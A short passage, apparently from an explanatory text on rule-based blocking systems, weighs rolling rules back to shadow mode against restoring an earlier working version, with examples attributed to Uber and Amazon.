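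Returning to shadow mode stops the false blocks but also removes the protection. Restoring an earlier version that worked well, as Uber does, is usually better. If only one rule is causing trouble, the shop can return that rule to shadow mode and keep enforcing the others. In a system like Amazon's, however, a rule that grants permission needs a replacement first.
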